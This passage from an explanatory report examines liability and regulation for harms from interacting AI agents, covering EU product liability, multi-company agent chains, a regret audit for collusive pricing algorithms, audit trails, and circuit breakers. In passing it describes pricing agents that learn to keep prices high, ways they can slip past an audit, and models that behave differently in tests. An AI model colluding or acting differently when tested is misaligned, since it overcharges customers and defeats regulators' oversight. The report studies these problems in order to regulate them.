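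It is uncertain whether the first of these would help the owner of the burnt house. Five rival fleets that happen to share a transformer are not obviously products used "together", and the charging agents affected the transformer, not one another. But the list in Article 7 is open-ended, so a court could reasonably decide that a charging program is unsafe if it works properly only when the neighbours don't have one. The court could reach this conclusion more easily if all five firms had bought the same program, because its manufacturer could have foreseen that the copies would start at the same moment.

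If the programs are defective, Article 12 makes their manufacturers jointly and severally liable, and Article 13 stops any of them from paying less because a third party contributed to the harm. The van firms would be liable only if they count as manufacturers, for instance because they developed their own software.

Article 10 makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence, if the product breaches a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes defectiveness or causation excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that it is likely. Under the preamble, claimants don't have to explain how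 an AI system works internally to show that they face such difficulties.

Defendants can rebut all these presumptions, though, and each manufacturer could prove that the van fire would have happened without its program. The directive doesn't define a causal link, so the owner would still need a national court to accept something like the NESS test.

The directive has two larger gaps. First, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was insufficient to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product. Manufacturers will probably try this defence when agents do something together that no test of a single agent would have revealed. Second, the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes *pure economic loss*, such as paying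 too much for a hotel room or selling shares at the bottom of a crash, so it would not have helped the victims in most of the cases described so far.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the *AI Liability Directive*, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about AI systems and connect a person's fault to what a system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it did not expect agreement on the proposal. *AI Agents & Autonomous Action* (Giessler, 2026) dates the proposal's withdrawal to October 2025.

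Giessler says the product directive does not cover "emergent, non-defect harm". The withdrawn law would not have helped victims of such harm much either, because it would have made fault easier to prove, and in these cases nobody was at fault. When no product is defective, victims must rely on contracts and national tort law, including any strict liability rules.

### Chains of agents from different companies

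The van firms can at least establish whose agents were charging that night. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026, describes systems in which it may be impossible to establish whose agents were involved. A user gives a task to Company X's agent, which hands part of it to Company Y's agent, which calls on Company Z's. No person chose this combination, and often there is no record of what the agents passed to one another.

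Srinivasan argues that several familiar doctrines fail here:

- The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, whereas these agents select one another while they work.
- An employer's liability for its employees, a common model for AI agents, requires a principal who authorised the action, and the chain of authority breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's.
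- Joint liability could work in theory, but a court can't compare contributions that nobody recorded.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that American law also varies from state to state. Since January 2026, the California statute AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This stops all three companies from using that defense but doesn't settle how much each owes.

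Srinivasan therefore wants lawmakers to require a record of every handoff, a verifiable identity for each agent, and explicit rules for dividing liability among the companies. In Europe, the record-keeping requirement could also force a company that kept no records to prove that its agent was safe, because the directive presumes that a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging.

Records would solve only part of the problem. They would show, for example, that Company Y's agent had passed on a false figure. But even perfect records would not show which van firm caused the fire, because the fire was overdetermined.

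### Proposals for who should pay

One proposal is strict liability for *deployers*, the firms that use agents. Deployers would pay for any harm their agents caused, however careful the firms had been. In the pollution example, this would cover the full 1,600, with A paying 600 and B 1,000 if the reference agent is an absent firm. It would also give firms a reason to consider both how much and how carefully they use agents.

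The main objection is that deployers often can't change the structure. Suppose a system that staggers the charging of all five fleets costs €300,000 and would prevent an otherwise certain fire. The system is worth buying, but a firm that expects to pay only €200,000 of the damage won't buy it alone. The five firms could pay €60,000 each, but only if they know about one another and can agree. In Srinivasan's chains, a deployer may not know which other agents were working on its behalf.

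Liability for whoever designs or runs the platform deals with this better. If the electricity network had to pay the €1 million, it would have good reason to buy the €300,000 system. Srinivasan suggests a similar rule for chains of agents, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. Platform liability seems the best of the proposals where one organisation could have prevented the harm by changing a rule. The agents' owners should probably still pay something, or they would have less reason to be careful.

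But in many markets nobody controls the structure. Fish and colleagues' language-model sellers reached high prices without a common platform, and the flash crash spread across exchanges with different owners. Platform liability could make such markets more common, since a company might avoid liability by publishing an open protocol and leaving others to run the agents.

Compulsory insurance or a pooled fund could compensate victims without anyone deciding which agent was to blame. Some European countries already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective. The directive also allows member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable firms are insolvent. A fund for emergent harm would also have to pay when there was no defect.

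The objection to a fund is that it weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If 1,000 firms contribute equally, a €1 million fire costs each of them €1,000, and none would spend €50,000 on a safety device to avoid that. Insurers could charge careful firms less, but they would first need to know which precautions work, which brings back the attribution problem. Insurers would also face many claims at once if most of their customers used the same model. A fund is therefore better suited to covering harms that have no operator than to replacing liability altogether.

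*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) keeps liability based on fault but proposes a new kind of evidence for it. In the paper's example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents can't be defendants because they aren't legal persons, the user's request was lawful, and the developer can argue that its product has many legitimate uses.

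Mukherjee and Chang propose that the court examine how the system operated. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then map how the people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and trace responsibility to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped the system. Mukherjee and Chang stress that this doesn't treat the AI as a person.

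Such a rule would reward developers for building in safety features, but it might also encourage them to build systems that leave little record of their predictions. More fundamentally, an agent's conduct can be misleading, as it was with Asker and colleagues' short-sighted sellers. In the van fire, each agent bought electricity when it was cheap. That conduct would be evidence of fault only if a careful firm would have designed the agent to allow for the other fleets, which is the same question an ordinary negligence case would raise.

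### How people assign causation when an AI is involved

Jurors decide many of these cases in the United States, and legal causation rests partly on common sense. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five experiments on how ordinary people in Britain and America assign causes. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role in the losses at 80 and the user's at 42.

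When the user ordered the hacking, the ratings reversed, to 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. When the AI gave the order and a person carried it out, participants still considered the person the greater cause. They were not simply applying a but-for test, because in both versions they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the person as without the AI.

Adding a developer that had skipped its safety tests lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. The developer was rated about 82 as a cause, although it was further from the theft than the AI. This suggests jurors would be willing to hold developers responsible even when the AI itself chose the harmful act.

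In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user did the same thing as in the basic story, but participants gave the user a causal rating of 25, compared with 51 from a separate group that read about a single AI. They rated each part separately and didn't have to divide a fixed total. The Shapley value has a similar weakness, since splitting one pricing program into two modules lowered the other program's share. A company that used a chain of agents might therefore seem less responsible than one that used a single agent for the same task.

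All the stories involved hacking, so the experiments don't show how people would judge harm when every agent behaved acceptably. But Carro and Lagnado cite earlier findings that people hold each participant less responsible when a harm is overdetermined. Jurors who judged the van fire this way might blame each of the five firms only slightly, even though the firms together burned down a house.

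## Oversight of agents, of their connections and of the whole system

A court acts after a harm has happened and has to find someone liable, while a regulator can act earlier and doesn't always need a culprit. The regulator can test and limit individual agents, control what passes between them, or set rules for the whole market. A tool that works at one of these levels may do nothing at the others, so a regulator that misjudges the cause of a harm can spend heavily on the wrong remedy.

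### Limits and tests for single agents

The simplest tool is a fixed limit on what an agent may do. A limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped Citigroup's mistaken order, whatever the reason for it. Limits work well against typing errors and runaway programs, but not against harm caused by orders that are each acceptable. The mutual fund in 2010 sold its contracts in pieces, and a limit on order size would probably have let most of those pieces through.

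In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall argued that trading algorithms based on neural networks need internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. He also proposed that a manager who uses a highly complex model has chosen it over a simpler one, and so is responsible if the difference between the two causes a problem. This standard is a replacement test with the simpler model as the reference agent.

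European rules already require firms to test and monitor their trading algorithms. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, told firms in April 2026 to focus that year's self-assessments partly on AI, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The AFM also expects firms to retest algorithms after material changes.

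Testing before release has well-known weaknesses, which *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes for pricing programs. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and real markets may produce inputs that no tester thought of. A developer can also hide bad behaviour from the tester, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars' emissions. Even an honest and thorough test of one agent misses harm that emerges from interactions between agents. For example, both bookshop programs would have passed a test against a rival with a steady price.

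### Prohibiting certain properties

In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making some pricing algorithms illegal because of their properties, whether or not their owners had agreed on anything. Courts ask for evidence of an agreement partly because they can't read a manager's mind, but they can examine a program by reading its code or by feeding it invented market data and watching what it does. His proposal would therefore cover sellers whose programs separately learn to keep prices high, who are not covered by Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

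A regulator would first have to define the forbidden property. If that property is punishing a rival's price cut, the regulator could use the forced price cut as a test. Tran and Yu's baseline could set the threshold, since a seller that is not punishing its rival still matches part of a cut. Calvano and colleagues' programs would fail this test, but Asker and colleagues' short-sighted sellers, which charge high prices because they learned badly, would pass. Reading a neural network's code would help little, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

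### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang would judge a seller by its results instead of its code. Their audit measures how much more the seller would have earned by consistently pricing otherwise, with its rivals' prices unchanged. They call this quantity *calibrated regret*, another name for swap regret. The regulator needs data from only one seller:

1. The seller records, for every round, the probability with which its program chose each price, the price it posted and the quantity it sold.
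2. The regulator estimates sales at the other prices. If the program had a one-in-ten chance of charging 0.50, did so and made a sale, that sale counts as ten. The extra weight makes up for the rounds in which the program charged something else.
3. For each price the seller charged, the regulator finds the most profitable replacement, such as "0.50 whenever you charged 0.60". The average gain per round from all these replacements is the regret.
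4. Since the regulator rarely knows the seller's cost, it repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result.
5. It adds a margin of error, which is larger if the program rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is below a threshold.

Before the margin of error, the calculation is

$$\hat R = \min_{c}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,\hat x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,\hat x_t(p_t)\bigr]$$

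Here p_t is the price in round t, σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, x̂_t(p) is the estimated quantity sold at price p, and c is the cost.

In Hartline and colleagues' example, one customer arrives per round and values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1. The sellers' costs are 0.10 and 0.20. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, and collusion to about 0.60 and 0.66. At the collusive prices, the first seller earns 0.171 per customer. If it charged 0.52 while its rival stayed at 0.66, it would earn 0.177, so its regret is about 0.006.

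A weaker audit would compare the seller's profit only with the profit from the best single price. Suppose the first seller can recognise customers who value both products below 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. This earns 0.178, slightly more than any single price would, so the seller passes the weaker audit. But it would earn 0.191 if it charged 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and the full audit includes that comparison.

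The audit catches algorithms that learn badly as well as those that retaliate. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes this as an advantage, since a regulator can identify both without telling them apart. However, the audit could also penalise a firm for incompetence. Hartline and colleagues reply that good algorithms are easy to obtain, so requiring them is not a heavy burden.

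The amount of data required is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the program chooses among ten prices and gives each at least a 1% chance in every round. The formula then requires more than 400 billion rounds to bring the margin of error down to 0.006 with 95% confidence. That figure covers the worst case, and the estimate would usually be accurate much sooner. But the regulator adds the worst-case margin to the estimate, so an honest seller with too little data also fails. A more lenient threshold would let that seller pass, but it would also let this cartel pass.

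*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the original audit's requirement that the program give every price some chance in every round. A seller may have good reasons never to charge certain prices. It can now leave them out, but the regulator then assumes that sales at those prices would have been as high as the data allow. The seller must show that its regret is low even on that assumption.

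The refined audit still has trouble when the regulator does not know a seller's costs. In the example, it cannot distinguish a seller that colludes at 0.60 from an honest seller with a cost of about 0.26 instead of 0.10. High prices can arise without anyone planning them, as they did when Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning programs that knew their true cost. The audit caught these programs when the regulator knew the cost fairly precisely, but not when the regulator allowed for a wide range of costs. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in each market, which makes the audit slower and easier to dispute.

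The audit can also miss collusion without threats. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market, the learner charges a high price but passes, because that price is its best reply to the other seller's lottery. Hartline and colleagues answer that the lottery seller would fail, since it could have earned far more by undercutting the learner. That is right if the regulator audits both sellers. If the lottery seller is exempt, perhaps because a person sets its prices, the regulator sees only the learner's pass, even though customers are overpaying.

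A seller can also fail the audit because of the market's structure. Of the two online shops that update prices at different speeds, the slow one would have earned more by charging less if its rival's price had stayed the same. It would therefore fail a precise audit, although it did nothing more than anticipate that the fast shop would respond to a cut. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they consider programs that take rivals' reactions into account a problem in themselves. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, raised the difficulty by asking how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The audit makes it possible to calculate whether a firm has followed such an order, but it doesn't make the order any fairer to the slow shop.

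### Identifiers and limits on shared data

When one company's agent can call on another's, a regulator investigating harm first needs to know whose agents took part. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status. The AFM also wants firms to keep records of each model's versions, retraining, changes of objective and human interventions. It describes trading by fully autonomous agents as not yet widespread, so these proposals mostly concern future trading.

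An identifier would solve the problem Srinivasan describes, that no one can establish which companies' agents worked on a task. Logs of messages and handoffs can also show where coordination between agents failed, but an investigator who wants to rerun the task, as Ma and colleagues did, needs the agents' saved state as well.

Regulators can also restrict what agents share, as the RealPage settlement does with landlords' private data. Such limits address coordination through a common supplier, but not programs that separately learn to charge high prices. A broader rule could forbid programs to exchange information in any form, even through their prices.

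Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that a complete ban of this kind would conflict with competent learning. They illustrate the proof with a learner whose circumstances change halfway through. One action earns 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1 per round in the second. Another loses 1 per round in the first half and earns 1 in the second, and a third always earns 0. Repeating any one action earns at most 0 overall. A learner with no swap regret has to adapt to the change, and so earns at least 1/4 per round on average. The history of play must therefore have given it valuable information. The full proof replaces the changing circumstances with another learning program.

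A law that banned programs from generating such information would therefore ban some of the programs most likely to compete properly. Hartline and colleagues concede that their games are worst cases and may not resemble ordinary markets. They would focus on shared suppliers, common price recommendations and pooled private data, and would legally protect algorithms that pass a statistical test. The RealPage settlement is compatible with this approach because each landlord's software can still learn from its own results.

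### The consolidated audit trail

American share trading offers a precedent for large-scale logging. After the 2010 crash, regulators needed almost five months to publish their final account, partly because the records were scattered among many exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a *consolidated audit trail*. It records every share or option order from the customer's broker to the final trade, including any changes, transfers and cancellations. Each customer keeps the same code across brokers, much as an AI agent would have to keep the same identifier across platforms.

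Building the trading database took most of a decade. The exchanges replaced the first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020. By 2024 the annual budget had reached roughly $250 million, several times the SEC's early estimate. Brokers and exchanges fought over who should pay, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding plan, partly because it let the exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers. Critics also objected to the government ordering a database of millions of investors' trades. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

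The trail would make the next investigation of a share-market crash much faster. But it doesn't cover futures, so it would omit the E-mini trades at the centre of the 2010 crash. It also doesn't include the trading programs, so investigators still couldn't run the replacement test that wasn't possible in Sarao's case. A similar trail for language-model agents would be even more sensitive, because their messages can contain business plans and personal details as well as prices and quantities.

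### Circuit breakers and price bands

Rules for the whole market can work without any of these records. A *circuit breaker* stops trading when prices have moved too far. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. *Price bands* restrict trading in individual shares. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% away from their average price over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Such bands would have prevented the sale of Accenture's shares for one cent in 2010.

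The five-second pause in E-mini trading is some evidence that stopping a market can help, though several other things happened at the same time. The market-wide circuit breaker halted American share trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. No collapse like that of 2010 followed, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group's members were assessing a system they helped to run, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

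Circuit breakers can also speed up selling, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose the market is down 6% and trading will stop for the day if the fall reaches 7%. A fund that needs cash by the evening has to sell now, even if it would rather wait. Other traders expect such sales and try to sell first, so the market reaches the limit sooner. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen in a model where every trader is rational. The breaker in that model narrows the day's range of prices but makes prices more volatile as they near the limit.

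China seemed to provide an example in January 2016. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after an index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market after a 7% fall. The index reached both limits on Monday, the rule's first day. On Thursday it fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of reopening, and the market closed about half an hour after trading began. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the collapse wasn't purely a magnet effect. But the limits were very close together, and traders who had seen the market close on Monday had good reason to sell quickly on Thursday.

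Despite this risk, circuit breakers have a great advantage over the tools for single agents, because nobody has to know who or what started the fall. But they respond only to sudden movements, so Calvano and colleagues' sellers could overcharge customers for years at a steady price without triggering one.

### What supervisors said in 2026

Supervisors now worry that AI agents will behave too much alike. The AFM report describes how, in April 2025, an X account with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, which it gave up when the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes this to trading models reacting to the same post, though human traders could also have reacted to it. It wants firms to test whether their models would behave like other models under stress. It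 also asks whether supervisors need more powers when interactions between models disrupt a market.

The AFM insists that firms remain fully accountable for the outcomes of their systems, but it also says that models can together produce outcomes that no single participant can foresee or control. These positions are hard to reconcile because a firm can reasonably answer for its own orders, but holding it accountable for everyone's combined orders would amount to strict liability.

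Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the same worry in June in *Agents of change*. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for low-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could make a stressed market more volatile. She thought it unrealistic for a human to approve every action, and said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Reuters saw this as a possible change of policy after the Bank had for years called existing rules sufficient (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*).

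In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Market-wide halts can interrupt a crash, but collusion requires a different remedy, something like the regret audit or a limit on shared data.

### Simulations, diversity and halts for AI agents

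The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding. Such simulations could be more useful than the model of the 2010 crash by Aldrich and colleagues, who had to invent the behaviour of their fast traders. A supervisor with legal access to firms' agents could run the actual agents, then replace one agent or change one rule before any harm occurred. The number of possible combinations of agents would still be a problem, and results could go out of date whenever a firm retrained its agent. Breeden also noted that some models behave differently in tests.

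Another remedy is to require firms to use different models. Hall gave the best argument for such a requirement in a 2024 speech, which is that once traders agree on the best kind of model, nobody has a financial reason to pay for an alternative, even if more variety would make the market safer. He conceded that neural networks might be as diverse as human traders, but his intuition was that they would not be.

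However, a rule that counts suppliers could easily fail. In Lee's pricing experiment, a market that mixed Gemini and Claude sellers came closer to monopoly profits than a market of either model alone. Different software can also respond to the same signal in the same way. Five van firms using five different programs would overload the transformer if they all bought electricity when it was cheap. A diversity rule should therefore apply to how agents behave under stress, which a regulator can find out only by testing them together.

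Breeden also suggested exploring a mechanism to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This would be quicker than finding the faulty model, but it could remove buyers along with sellers, and a scarcity of buyers was a large part of the problem in 2010. If a halt applied only to AI agents and they had been supplying most of the bids, prices could fall further while people traded without them. Stopping all trading avoids this but may cause a magnet effect. Nobody yet has experience of how such a halt would work with AI agents.

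### Who bears the burden

Rules for the whole market burden people who did nothing wrong. Germany's noon rule applies even to petrol stations that don't use pricing software. A circuit breaker stops trading for an investor who needs cash as well as for the firm whose program is malfunctioning. Such a burden is easier to justify when it lasts 15 minutes and the harm is large and sudden than when it is permanent and might save customers a few cents.

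Such rules may also make firms less careful. Suppose a firm's own checks stop nine out of ten faulty orders, and the exchange's checks stop nine out of ten of the rest, so that one in a hundred gets through. If the firm drops its checks because it relies on the exchange's, one in ten gets through, and the market is less safe than the exchange's rule intended. Regulators can reduce this risk by continuing to enforce firms' own duties, as the FCA did when it fined Citigroup for weak controls.

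Rules for single agents put the burden on the firms that choose and profit from the agents, which seems fairer. But the van fire could happen even if a regulator enforced those rules perfectly, because each charging program would pass any test that left out the other four. A rule that staggered charging times would prevent that fire, but it wouldn't stop a single faulty charger from burning down the garage.
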